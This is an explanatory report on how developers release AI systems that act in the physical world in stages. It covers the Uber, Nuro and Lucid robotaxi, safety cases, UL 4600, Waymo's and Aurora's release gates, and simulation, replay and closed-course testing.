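# Staged release of AI applications that act in the physical world, from closed testing to the public

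## What a staged release is and why AI applications need one

A staged release makes a system available in steps, each wider than the last and each conditional on evidence from the one before. Developers of robotaxis, medical assistants, hazard-warning apps and software agents that control equipment all use some version of it. A fault in any of these products can injure somebody, and no developer can find every fault beforehand. The early steps are closed testing, in which the developer tries the system in simulation, on private ground or with its own staff before any member of the public can use it. A limited public beta usually follows, with restrictions on who can use the system, where or when they can use it, or which functions are available.

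Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur. Developers count it in units that suit the product, such as miles, trips, cases or users. Many of the people exposed are non-users, meaning people the system can harm who never chose to use it. Examples are a pedestrian at a crossing, a patient whose physician consults a diagnostic program, and a motorist behind a driver who brakes hard at a false earthquake alert. Closed testing on public roads still exposes non-users, even though no users ride in the car. Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, recounts how one of Uber's earlier test cars in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car had a human check, meaning a person who can correct the system before harm occurs, but that person, the safety operator, was watching a television show on her phone.

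A gate between two stages is a decision point with evidence requirements fixed beforehand. Each requirement, called an acceptance criterion, may be a number (at most so many interventions per thousand miles) or a quality (support staff can reach any passenger who calls). For larger gates, a developer may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, published the framework for its safety case in August 2026. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), the framework covers how engineers identify hazards, test for failures, measure risk and decide whether to release a software update. The "stated setting" is a set of operating limits: the places, times, weather, functions and users for which the system is approved. In the driving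 industry, these limits are called the operational design domain. A system can be "safe enough" even though some residual risk will remain after all precautions.

The phrase "staged release" is also used for releases meant to limit deliberate misuse. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It published increasingly large versions between February and November. This report is about a different danger, that a system will malfunction when used by people who mean no harm. A small stage can show a developer how often to expect malfunctions in a bigger one, because a malfunction that happens once in ten thousand trips among the first riders will happen at about that rate among later ones if conditions stay the same. A small stage is less informative about misuse. Misusers look for weaknesses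 to exploit, so a year without abuse among vetted users is weak evidence about the first week without vetting. A robotaxi company can also order its cars back to the depot if they malfunction, whereas OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 once people had copied its weights (the numbers that make up the trained program).

### The usual stages

| Stage | Who can come to harm | What the developer can learn only there |
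|---|---|---|
| Simulation and private ground | At most the test crew | How the system handles dangers that nobody may stage among the public |
| Shadow mode | Nobody, through the system's choices | How often those choices differ from a person's under live conditions |
| Supervised use by staff | Staff and non-users | What the system's own actions lead to, and how often a person has to step in |
| Unsupervised use by staff | Staff and non-users, with no one on the spot to step in | Whether the system gets itself out of trouble |
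| Invited users | A few outsiders who accepted the terms, and non-users | How people who did not build the product misunderstand it |
| Limited public beta | Anyone inside the limits | What strangers do with the system, and which rare events come with volume |
| General release | Everyone | The rarest faults, and the effects of sheer numbers |

In shadow mode, the system runs on live conditions and records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. A medical assistant in shadow mode reads today's cases and files its recommendations where the treating physician does not see them. This carries little risk, but once the system's choice differs from the person's, the developer cannot learn from the record what would have followed. If driving software would have braked and the driver did not, nobody finds out whether the car behind would have stopped in time. The developer can find out only by letting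 the system act, so the next stage puts someone at risk.

No standard defines this list of stages, and developers merge them, repeat them, and name them loosely. For example, Electrek (2026) described the start of rides for Uber employees as "public test rides". Some products cannot go through every stage in their final form. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals for a safety driver to use, so a developer of such a car has to collect supervised miles in another vehicle or find a substitute for them.

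### The Uber, Nuro and Lucid robotaxi

A robotaxi being prepared for the San Francisco Bay Area has gone from its first test cars to driverless tests on public roads in little more than a year, but it has not yet reached the later stages of its release. Lucid builds the car, an electric SUV called the Gravity. Nuro supplies the driving software, and Uber will own the fleet and take bookings.

The first test cars arrived in September 2025. A Nuro spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) that people were still driving them manually at the end of October. Manual driving counts as shadow mode only if the software runs alongside and someone records what it would have done. In December the software began to drive, with an operator ready to take over. Lucid and its partners announced this stage in January and said the programme also included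 closed-course tests and simulation (Lucid, 2026), so these earlier methods continued after the road tests began.

Some of that early work tests how two companies' products function together. According to GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026), Nuro's software specifies only a rate of deceleration. The Lucid vehicle then divides the work between its electric drivetrain, which recovers energy as it slows the car, and its hydraulic brakes, while sensors report how much braking force is available. In a simulation of the software alone, engineers would have to assume that the car slows as requested. To test that assumption, they can connect real components to a simulated road, a method called hardware-in-the-loop simulation. Lucid lists this method among its checks before deployment, along with closed-course driving and cycles of extreme temperature.

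The next stage added passengers. Nuro's *A Milestone Toward Robotaxi Deployment* (2026) announced rides for Uber employees on 13 April. According to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*, selected staff could request a car in the ordinary Uber app, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. A stage like this tests pickups, drop-offs and whether riders find the right vehicle, which can't be tested with an empty car. Employees aren't typical riders, though, because they know the product and have some stake in its success. In April, they could also still ask the safety operator what was going on.

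Nuro went back to private ground when it removed the safety operator from its cars. Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, reports that the company first ran the cars without a driver on its closed course in Las Vegas, where the tests covered encounters with pedestrians and other road users who ignore the right of way. This step is worth copying. A car with nobody in the driver's seat is in one respect a new system, even if its software has not changed, because the operator is no longer there to catch its errors.

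On 24 November 2026 the partners announced that driverless tests had begun on public roads in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. All four cities are in Santa Clara County, so the tests started in a smaller area than the state permit allows, which according to Electrek also includes San Mateo County. In Houston operators were still behind the wheel, so the same product was at a different stage in each place. The usual list of stages doesn't include driving without a supervisor or passengers, as the Bay Area cars do until the employee rides begin. During this stage, the only people the cars could hurt are outside them, and nearly all of those people are non-users.

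Each stage of a staged release relies on evidence from the stage before. Kothari writes in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that more than 100 Gravitys are part of the driverless tests, all with hardware and software upgrades over the cars in the previous phase. The upgrades are presumably improvements, but they mean that the supervised miles were driven in a somewhat different machine. How much of the evidence from those miles still applies depends on what changed, and a new sensor or a retrained model would affect it more than a new bracket would.

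Employees are to take the first driverless rides "in the coming months", and the public launch is due in the first quarter of 2027. When the car stops for a pedestrian, a passenger in the back may not be able to see why. The cabin screen is meant to show the reason, and there are controls to contact support or ask the car to pull over. The supervised rides could not test whether this is enough, and as GeekRadar points out, the employees will be the first to find out. As announced, the plan then goes from employees to paying customers, with no separate stage for invited users. All of this has to fit into the roughly four months between the first driverless tests on public roads and the end of March.

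In January the partners had still expected to launch before the end of 2026. The delay could mean that the companies were holding the cars back until they had the evidence to pass a release gate, or that parts were late. An outsider cannot tell which, because the companies have announced dates and places but not the acceptance criteria behind them. In a general account of its method, Nuro says it validates single modules, then verifies the whole system for the intended operating limits, then validates the vehicles on public roads, and launches when they meet a set of goals. The account includes no thresholds. The goals come from commercial staff as well as safety, legal and policy staff, and it is unclear what happens when they disagree.

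### Why learned software needs the stages more

Conventional software also ships with faults, and careful firms release it in steps too, but its developers can establish more about it before release. If a programmer has written a rule that stops the car at a red light, a colleague can read the rule, check it against the requirement and often work out every case in which it applies. A learned system gets its behaviour from examples. Its "rule" for red lights is spread over millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and the code contains only instructions for multiplying them. Some developers add a part that people can check in the conventional way. The January announcement, for example, describes Nuro's software as a learned model combined with "clear, verifiable safety logic". Such logic can forbid certain actions outright, but it cannot ensure that the model perceives the street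 correctly. A rule never to drive into a pedestrian does not help if the model has mistaken the pedestrian for a shadow. Engineers therefore have to watch the system to find out how it behaves.

Testers can only observe the situations that happen to come up. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd situation on the road, such as a mattress in the lane or a man in costume directing traffic, and each occurs on average once in a million miles. A test fleet that drives 500,000 miles will run into about 500 odd situations. Because some kinds will repeat, it will meet only about 390 of the thousand, leaving about 610 to be met for the first time after public release. A service that drives ten million miles a year will meet practically all of them, around ten times each. Simulation helps with the kinds that somebody has thought of. Lucid writes of its own tests that "Every edge case is stress-tested",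 which can only be true of the edge cases on Lucid's list.

Conditions also change over time. Roadworks move, a new type of scooter appears, or a hospital buys a different scanner whose images differ slightly from the ones the assistant learned from. Such changes also affect programs made of hand-written rules, but the programmers can usually tell which assumption failed. A learned system may keep giving confident answers with no sign that they have become unreliable. Releasing a system also changes how people behave around it, and nobody can collect data on that before the system is in use. Pedestrians who learn that a robotaxi always yields may start to step out in front of it, and physicians who have seen an assistant be right two hundred times may read its next answer less carefully.

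Some evidence can come only from real use, but real use is risky because the developer knows least about the system when the first outsiders use it. A staged release therefore keeps exposure small while the developer still knows little. Expected harm is the rate of harm multiplied by the exposure. Suppose a developer's tests have shown only that serious harm occurs in fewer than one trip in 10,000. At that worst rate, a stage of 1,000 trips would bring 0.1 expected serious accidents, and a launch with a million trips would bring 100. The true rate may be far lower, but no one knows it yet. Every copy of learned software also has the same faults, so a hundred cars with the same model will all misread the same mattress, whereas human drivers differ in their weaknesses. Because the cars share the model, a rollback (returning users to an earlier version, or withdrawing a function) fixes the whole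 fleet together, though it doesn't help anyone already hurt.

If a robotaxi is already safer than the drivers it would replace, or a warning app already catches disasters that people now miss, then every month of limited access allows injuries that the system would have prevented. This is a serious objection to a slow release, but it assumes the system works as well as hoped. The early stages exist to test that assumption, so a developer cannot rely on it at the first stage. The objection is much stronger after some millions of miles, when the accident rate is known, and a developer or regulator who still holds the system back should explain the delay to the public.

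## Deciding beforehand what each stage must show

The companies behind the Bay Area robotaxi may well have written down, internally, what the cars have to show before each stage. If so, it matters when they did it, because a developer who chooses the test after seeing the results can often find one that the system has passed. Suppose a team tracks five unrelated measures of safety, and a system that is not ready has a 20% chance of looking good on any one of them by luck. The system passes one time in five if the team names its measure in advance, but about two times in three if the team picks whichever measure came out best. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a team with a launch date tends to believe that the measure with the good result was the important one all along.

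### Claims, arguments and evidence

Developers of driverless vehicles usually use a safety case, a method older than their industry, to set out what a stage must show. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) note that engineers in other industries often did this kind of analysis only after a disaster, and cite the inquiry into the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Favarò and colleagues work at Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service.

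A safety case has one main claim, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Nobody can test that directly, so the writers keep breaking it into narrower claims until a test result, a training record or an audit can settle each one. The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels of claims, and a folder of passed tests doesn't include it. For example, if a car stopped for a dummy pedestrian in all 500 trials, that supports "the car stops for pedestrians" only if the sensors detect the dummy roughly as they would a person and some of the trials took place in the dark. The writers of a safety case have to state such conditions, and a reviewer can then dispute them.

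Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, has published the upper levels of its safety case. The top claim in Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) is "Our Self-Driving Vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads." Five claims support it: the vehicle drives proficiently, it stays acceptably safe when parts fail, the company finds and corrects safety problems, the vehicle copes with misuse and unavoidable events, and the company deserves trust. Claim G3.1, which falls under the third, is that staff measure and analyse safety indicators and use them to monitor safety. Aurora lists test results, peer reviews, audits and assessments as possible evidence for such a claim. Because a good result from a careless test is weak evidence, Aurora needs both product evidence, such as the test result, and process evidence, which shows that the people who produced the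 result worked with enough rigour and independence.

Waymo uses a table instead of a tree. For each acceptance criterion, it defends the claims that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the software meets it. For collision avoidance, Waymo simulates conflicts started by another road user and compares its software with a computer model of a sober, attentive driver. The software has to do at least as well as the model across groups of scenarios. A critic could accept every simulation result and still dispute the first claim by questioning whether this model is the right benchmark. The table also has columns for limitations and for alternatives that were considered and rejected. Favarò and her co-authors added these two columns because critics of safety cases, notably the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, had warned that the format leads people to collect only evidence that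 supports their conclusion.

### How the top claim changes from stage to stage

The top claim for a first supervised stage might be "safe enough for 20 supervised vehicles on these streets in dry weather". For the last stage, it is "safe enough for general use". While safety drivers sit in the cars, much of the argument covers how the company hires and trains them and whether they can take over in time. Once the drivers leave, harder claims replace these. For example, Aurora's case for trucks with an operator includes a claim that only qualified operators have access to the vehicles and their keys, which is unnecessary when there is no operator.

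Aurora's safety case for driving on public roads with an operator has about 200 claims (Aurora, 2022). The case without an operator has almost 500, and the case for driverless trucks that customers own and run has about 550. Counting claims is a crude measure, because the same argument can be split into more or fewer of them. Still, the increase suggests that much more has to be argued once there is no operator. Aurora uses checklists instead of a safety case when people drive the trucks by hand or an operator supervises on a closed track. This seems sensible, because the amount of paperwork should depend on how many people could get hurt.

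The claim should also state the number of vehicles, since expected harm grows with exposure. A developer might be able to defend the claim for 20 cars but not for 2,000 of the same cars, because with 20 there is time to find a rare fault before it injures somebody.

### UL 4600 and the updating of a case

The main standard for such cases is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research produced, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Under its definition, a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The standard also contains long lists of topics for the writer to consider, such as unusual road conditions, so that none is overlooked. It does not set a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate, so following it is not the same as passing a driving test. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that it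 has criteria for assessing a finished case but no procedure for constructing one. ULSE, the standards body behind it, says companies use it as guidance rather than as a certification programme.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sets out the definitions in UL 4600, which are close to circular. A vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, and "acceptable" means sufficient to reach the overall risk that the safety case determines. The developer therefore sets the level of risk that its own vehicle must meet. There is a decent reason for this, since no single number would suit both a lorry on a motorway and a delivery robot on a pavement. But anyone who reads a safety case should check what level was set before weighing the evidence. UL 4600 is stricter in another respect, because it judges the vehicle's total risk and strongly recommends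 adding up the separate risks. A thousand hazards that each cause harm once in a billion miles look negligible individually, but together they cause harm once in a million miles.

UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking the safety case once the vehicle is in use, using safety performance indicators. Many of these are leading indicators, which are frequent, measurable events that signal rarer harm. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives hard braking as an example. One hard stop may have prevented a crash and is no cause for concern. But if the rate climbs above its usual level, a claim such as that the truck detects stopped traffic early enough is in doubt, even though nobody has crashed. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, observe that developers often don't state why an indicator bears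 on safety. They propose monitoring the indicators too, to see whether they perform as expected. If hard braking turned out to be a poor predictor of crashes, a steady rate would be no reason for reassurance.

The decision whether to move a system to the next stage depends on a prediction of how it will perform there, which later operation will confirm or refute. The developer should therefore record the prediction as well as the decision. If a fleet brakes hard half as often as forecast, it has done better than expected, but the result also shows that the forecasts are unreliable, and the next one may be too optimistic.

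### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public description of a gate. It lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases a new configuration of its system. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company does this analysis for software updates that affect safety, for new areas and for new vehicle models.

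| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| **Performance of the car** | |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the software handles conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often and how long cars stop improperly, crawl or get stranded, including near fast roads |
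| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios, and how often the cars break priority rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could injure people badly, and how fast staff still discover new ones |
| **Work of the staff** | |
| System safety | Whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and acted on them |
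| Cybersecurity | Whether staff have assessed and reduced the risk from known weaknesses |
| Verification and validation | Which requirements have not passed their tests, and how much risk that leaves |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with each reported bug on the assumption of the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed every remaining risk above "very low" and met the deadlines for resolving it |
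| Field safety | Whether the monitoring of the fleet can find new dangers and, if necessary, suspend the service |

Favarò and her co-authors name system safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety as examples of process criteria. The criteria for cybersecurity and severity estimates seem to belong with them, since staff meet both largely by working through a list of problems.

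The performance criteria partly check one another. A car that stops whenever it is unsure would score very well on collisions but badly on impeded progress, which counts delays to other vehicles and cars that staff have to fetch. The high-severity criterion includes an estimate of how many kinds of dangerous scenario the company hasn't yet found. The more often engineers are still finding new kinds, the more there probably are left to find.

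Process criteria are easier to meet without making anyone safer, because a team can complete every scheduled analysis and still have analysed the wrong things. They are included because performance figures cover only what has already happened on the road or in a simulator. The best available evidence about a danger that has not yet appeared is that competent people looked for it methodically.

Waymo sets the target for each criterion, or reconfirms the old one, before each round of evaluation. The paper describes what Waymo measures but doesn't give the targets, so readers can't tell how well the cars have to perform. Some of Waymo's other publications explain how it derives particular targets. The paper argues that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, and that they must first agree on which measures to use.

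### Who decides, and what an approval contains

Three tiers of people at Waymo take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who recommends its target in advance and later writes and presents a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff turns the owners' recommendations into guidance on targets. When the results are in, the committee drafts a recommendation on the release. A safety board approves both the targets and the release, and is accountable for the whole process. One merit of this arrangement is that the board commits to the targets before it sees the results, so it would have to go back on its own decision to approve a release that missed one.

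It is free to do so because no criterion outranks the others and the board combines them by judgement, not by formula. Favarò and her co-authors write that an unreasonable risk seldom shows up as one failing indicator, though they add that single events have blocked releases in the past. Arithmetic partly supports them. If a good release has a 5% chance of missing each of twelve independent targets by bad luck, it will miss at least one of them 46% of the time. At that rate, if Waymo required every release to meet every target, it would hold back nearly half of its good releases, or its staff would learn to propose easy targets. However, a board with this freedom can excuse a poor result on pedestrians because the car did well on other criteria, and no outsider would find out. A smaller developer might do better with two or three absolute requirements and a written reason for every other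 target it misses.

The board also decides how the release goes ahead. It can leave a new ability, such as driving in denser fog, outside the operating limits. It can introduce the software to part of the fleet first, with extra monitoring, and it can cap the total miles. It can also divide those miles between cities. Suppose the company expects one minor collision per million miles in a dry city and three in a rainy one. A million miles split evenly would bring two expected collisions, while 800,000 in the dry city and 200,000 in the rainy one would bring 1.4. These restrictions give the board options between full approval and refusal, but they also make it tempting to approve a release with restrictions when the board should refuse it.

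Separate reviews check whether the support staff and the incident team are ready for the release. Waymo can add another review when the vehicle changes substantially, for example when it gets new sensors. The Lucid fleet changed in roughly this way between its supervised and driverless tests.

Aurora's rule looks stricter than Waymo's, but it allows the company to accept a known risk. Before trucks drive without an operator on public roads, Aurora must close the safety case, meaning that it has evidence or a decision for every claim. When the system fails the test for a requirement, staff identify the risk and then resolve or reduce it, or the company's Safety Review Board accepts it. The board consists of senior leaders, who can approve, restrict or postpone an operation. Aurora also considers business and legal risks before a release. It followed this process before launching its driverless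 trucking service in April 2025, and *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025), written by its chief safety officer, reports that it has since closed cases for several further releases. Both companies rely on the judgement of a small group of executives. They differ more in what they have made public, so a newcomer could learn what to argue from Aurora's published claims and how to run the meeting from Waymo's published procedure.

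### What testers at nine companies do

Waymo and Aurora are unusually far along, and both have an interest in presenting their methods favorably. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers companies less in the public eye. It draws on interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving, each at a different company, in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. Each interview lasted about an hour and followed nine questions, including one about the goals and acceptance criteria of each testing activity. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes without a list prepared in advance.

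None of the interviewees described a threshold that would work for every system. One measured results against requirements that the company had written before the test campaign. Another described release in phases, each with a mileage target. Two looked for saturation, the point at which they had enough driving data and the vehicle kept behaving as expected as mileage increased. Another distinguished certification tests, which set a minimum, from comparison with human drivers, which is a higher standard. Two admitted to relying partly on engineering experience when it was unclear how much was enough, and two said that time and resources influenced how much testing took place. A system analyst in Sweden, whose company structures its safety arguments formally, said that the top-level question of what counts as "safe enough" remained hard to resolve.

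The study cannot show how common each practice is. Nine people are too few to represent an industry, seven of them came through the researchers' own contacts, and none was based in the United States. Each company was represented by only one person, so we cannot tell whether a colleague would have given the same account. The study is better evidence that experienced testers have no secret formula, since it would be odd for none of the nine to mention one. The remark about time and resources is perhaps the most useful for someone planning a release. A shortage of time will affect the decision even if the criteria don't mention it, but having criteria in place beforehand at least makes that effect visible.

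Song and her co-authors also propose a framework with gates, although nobody has yet tried it from end to end in a real project. One helpful feature is that each gate has more than two outcomes. A system may go forward, go forward under narrower operating limits, go back for more tests or data, or go back to the designers.

### The developer as author and examiner

Sceptics will object that developers both set the tests and judge the results. The wording of UL 4600 gives this objection some support, since the writer of the safety case defines what "safe" means. Practice supports it too, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that engineers sometimes draw up the diagram of a safety case after making the decisions it documents.

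Waymo's first answer is to separate the roles. Certified safety experts who had no part in developing or running the evaluation methods led the writing of its safety case. The owners of the methods check that the text describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor but not an external one, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Internal separation helps against self-deception, because a colleague with no stake in a method will notice weaknesses its inventor has stopped seeing. It helps much less against commercial pressure, since everybody involved has the same employer and launch date.

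Outside assessment should do better there, though much depends on what the assessor examines. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry consortium's best practice and an international standard. This is useful evidence about how Waymo manages its safety case, but it doesn't establish whether the targets are high enough.

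Edge Case's 2026 review of Aurora's safety case went into the content in more depth. Over three months, the firm examined the structure of the whole case and chose for itself which claims to check against the evidence. It concluded that the case was well structured and that hard facts supported the claims. However, Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although the firm says that he has no part in selecting projects or influencing reports. The review also began in the first quarter of 2026, many months after the first driverless launch, so it could not have been used to decide whether that stage should go ahead.

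In *Independence and Safety*, the vehicle-safety expert Koopman raises good questions for judging arrangements like these. He asks whether the assessor puts the opinion in writing or keeps it verbal in case things go wrong later, and whether a negative opinion amounts to a veto. He also writes that for life-critical systems, an external body must accredit the assessor's independence. Both companies' published arrangements fail the veto test because a board of the company's own leaders makes the final decision.

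Publication is the remaining reply, but so far the companies have published the less revealing parts. Waymo's guidelines omit the thresholds, and Aurora's public framework, as *Toward a Harmonized Approach* remarks, gives claims without the evidence for them. Outsiders can still check the outcome. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. This is strong evidence that Waymo's gates have not been letting through cars that crash more than people do. But the cars had to drive those miles to produce it, so nobody could have asked for it at an early stage.

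On the whole, the objection is a good reason to doubt the verdict "safe enough" and a weaker reason to doubt the rest. A company that assesses its own work can still find real faults, and both companies appear to take the work seriously. The easiest improvement would be to give a regulator or an insurer a dated copy of the targets before the evidence comes in. The company could still keep the targets secret from competitors, but it could no longer change them unnoticed.

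### Gates for an app that warns cyclists of ice

The same method works for a product that doesn't drive a vehicle and has a much smaller budget. A hypothetical example is an app that sounds a tone on a cyclist's phone when the road ahead is probably icy, using weather data, road sensors and records of earlier rides. It can do harm in at least three ways. It may miss ice under a rider who has come to trust it. A false warning may make someone brake or swerve in front of a car. If false warnings are frequent, riders will learn to ignore the true ones. All the numbers in this table are invented, and a real developer would have to calculate how many icy stretches are enough. A "hit" is an icy stretch that inspectors found on foot and that the app had flagged.

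| Stage | Claim | Evidence before it starts | Limit on exposure | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Recording warnings that nobody can hear endangers nobody | No tone sounds in 200 trial runs | 20 staff phones, one town | Any warning reaches a rider |
| Staff hear warnings | Safe enough for 20 briefed staff on familiar routes by day | 90% hits on 200 icy stretches; at most one false warning per 20 rides | The same 20 people, daylight only | One fall on missed ice, or one dangerous swerve after a warning |
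| Invited users | Safe enough for 300 cyclists who know that the app can miss ice | 90% hits on 200 new stretches, half of them in the dark; staff ride no faster where the app is silent | 300 people, same town | Two falls on missed ice, one serious injury with a link to the app, or a 5% rise in speed where the app is silent |
| Limited public beta | Safe enough for any adult cyclist in two towns | 95% hits on 500 stretches across both towns, with bridges counted separately; a drill in which staff switch off all warnings within ten minutes | 5,000 people; no warnings outside the two towns | Hits below 90% in any week with 50 or more checked stretches, or one serious injury with a link to the app |
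| General release | Safe enough for any cyclist where the app has fresh road data | A full winter in both towns; 95% hits in a third town whose data the developers never used; no more falls per icy ride than among cyclists without the app | One new region at a time, each after its own shadow period | Warnings off in any region where road data is over an hour old or hits fall below 90% |

The developer counts icy stretches rather than rides or weeks, because in a mild winter only 100 of 10,000 rides might have ice on the route, and the other 9,900 would provide no evidence about missed ice. A developer who had promised to move on "after one successful winter" could do so just because the weather was mild. If the developer instead fixes the required number of icy stretches beforehand, a mild winter means waiting for the next one. That delay is expensive, so the developer should accept the possibility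 before giving investors a date.

The stop rules become less strict about falls as the stages grow. Among 20 staff, a single fall on ice the app missed justifies a pause, because falls will be few and somebody can investigate each one. Among 5,000 cyclists, people will fall every icy week whatever the app does, so a rule that counted every fall would stop the service in the first icy week. The rule therefore shifts to the hit rate and to serious injuries linked to the app. The speed check covers the danger that riders come to rely on the warnings, which shadow mode cannot reveal because riders don't hear them.

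A firm of ten people won't hire TÜV SÜD, but it could give the dated table to the town's road inspectors or a cycling club and ask them to do the counting. It should also decide in advance what to do with a mixed result, such as 97% hits on open roads and 70% on bridges. Going ahead "except on bridges" resembles the restrictions that Waymo's board can impose, but Waymo's software can keep its cars off excluded roads. Cyclists would still ride over frosty bridges, hear no warning and conclude that there was no ice. The restriction would work only if the app gave a distinct signal at every bridge to show that it could not judge the surface there, and the developers would have to test that signal too.

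## Testing before there are users

Closed testing can supply much of the evidence for the first gates. Each step from the simulator towards public roads makes a trial more expensive and usually more dangerous, so it is best to find as many faults as possible with the cheaper methods. Every method can also give false reassurance, and the warning sign differs by method.

### Simulated scenarios

In a scenario test, engineers simulate a situation, such as a car cutting in 15 metres ahead, and check whether the software handles it. They can then shorten the gap metre by metre and run thousands of variants overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage with people. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Waymo takes scenarios from its road and closed-course logs and writes others from scratch. Its collision avoidance tests include thousands of scenarios.

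The pass rate on such a list doesn't measure how often the software will crash. If the software fails ten scenarios in 1,000, those ten might come up every day or once in a century. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how to calculate risk from test results by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by the probability of a crash and by the harm the crash would do, then adding up the products. Suppose a sharp cut-in happens once per 1,000 miles and the software crashes in one cut-in out of 10,000. Cut-ins then account for one crash per ten million miles. The total will tend to be too low because it leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of, however dangerous.

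Engineers can test a self-driving car on a fixed set of scenarios, rather like a driving licence exam, or in long runs of simulated traffic modelled on recorded human driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an outside tester do both. Crashes are so rare in realistic traffic that measuring their rate in simulation would take far too long, so the simulator makes other drivers behave dangerously more often than real ones do, and the engineers correct for this afterwards. If reckless cut-ins are 100 times as common in the simulator as on the road, each crash that follows from one counts as a hundredth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, doesn't distort the estimated crash rate as long as the traffic model is right. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model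 assumes, the estimate will be too low, and engineers won't be able to tell from the simulation.

Simulators are better for testing some things than others. Several testers in the nine-company interview study said that a simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its route through traffic may be useless for testing how it perceives its surroundings, because shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce. Waymo looks for differences between the simulator and the road by braking a real car hard on a closed course and comparing it with the simulated car. If the real car needs 30 metres to stop and the simulated one 27, every simulated near miss of less than three metres could be a collision. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that test results have value as evidence only if the developer has validated the tools used to produce them, including the dummies on the test track.

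### Replay of recorded data

In replay, engineers feed recordings from past use into a new version of the software. They don't have to invent the situations, and Waymo notes that individual developers can run the test themselves on large amounts of recorded driving. The method also suits a medical assistant, which can work through last year's cases once the final diagnoses are known.

Replaying recorded traffic is a less reliable test than running a program on old medical files, because other drivers would have reacted to the new software, whereas a patient's diagnosis stays the same when a program reads the file. If the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, the other cars still move as they did in the recording, and the one behind may pass straight through the simulated car. Replay is therefore least reliable for the versions that differ most from the one that made the recording,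 which are also the versions that most need testing.

Replay also becomes misleading when engineers use the same recordings to improve the software and to test it. They fix each failure until the software passes, so after a while a good score mainly shows that they have fixed the failures in those recordings. Suppose a new version handles 98% of the familiar recordings and 91% of those from last week. The 91% is the better estimate of how it will do next week, and a widening gap between the two figures indicates that the old collection is no longer a good test. The simplest precaution is to keep some recordings away from the engineers until the test.

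### Closed courses

A closed-course test uses the real car, with its brakes, sensors and delays, and a dummy pedestrian. It can expose problems that a simulator might miss because nobody modelled them, such as a brake that responds late or a camera blinded by low sun. But each run takes minutes and a crew, so a course allows far fewer runs than a simulator.

The number of test runs matters most when a fault is intermittent. Some testers in the interview study described critical failures that they could not reproduce. If a fault appears in one run out of 50, a crew that repeats the test 20 times will see no failure two times in three, and may wrongly conclude that they have fixed it. If a car passes on the test course but needs help in the same situation on the road, the course is misleading. The staged version lacked something present on the road, perhaps a parked van or a second pedestrian.

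### Shadow mode at a weather centre

Shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if a car's choices had been carried out. Weather forecasting doesn't have this problem, because a forecast doesn't affect the weather. If two forecasts for Thursday are made on Monday, anyone can check on Thursday which was closer.

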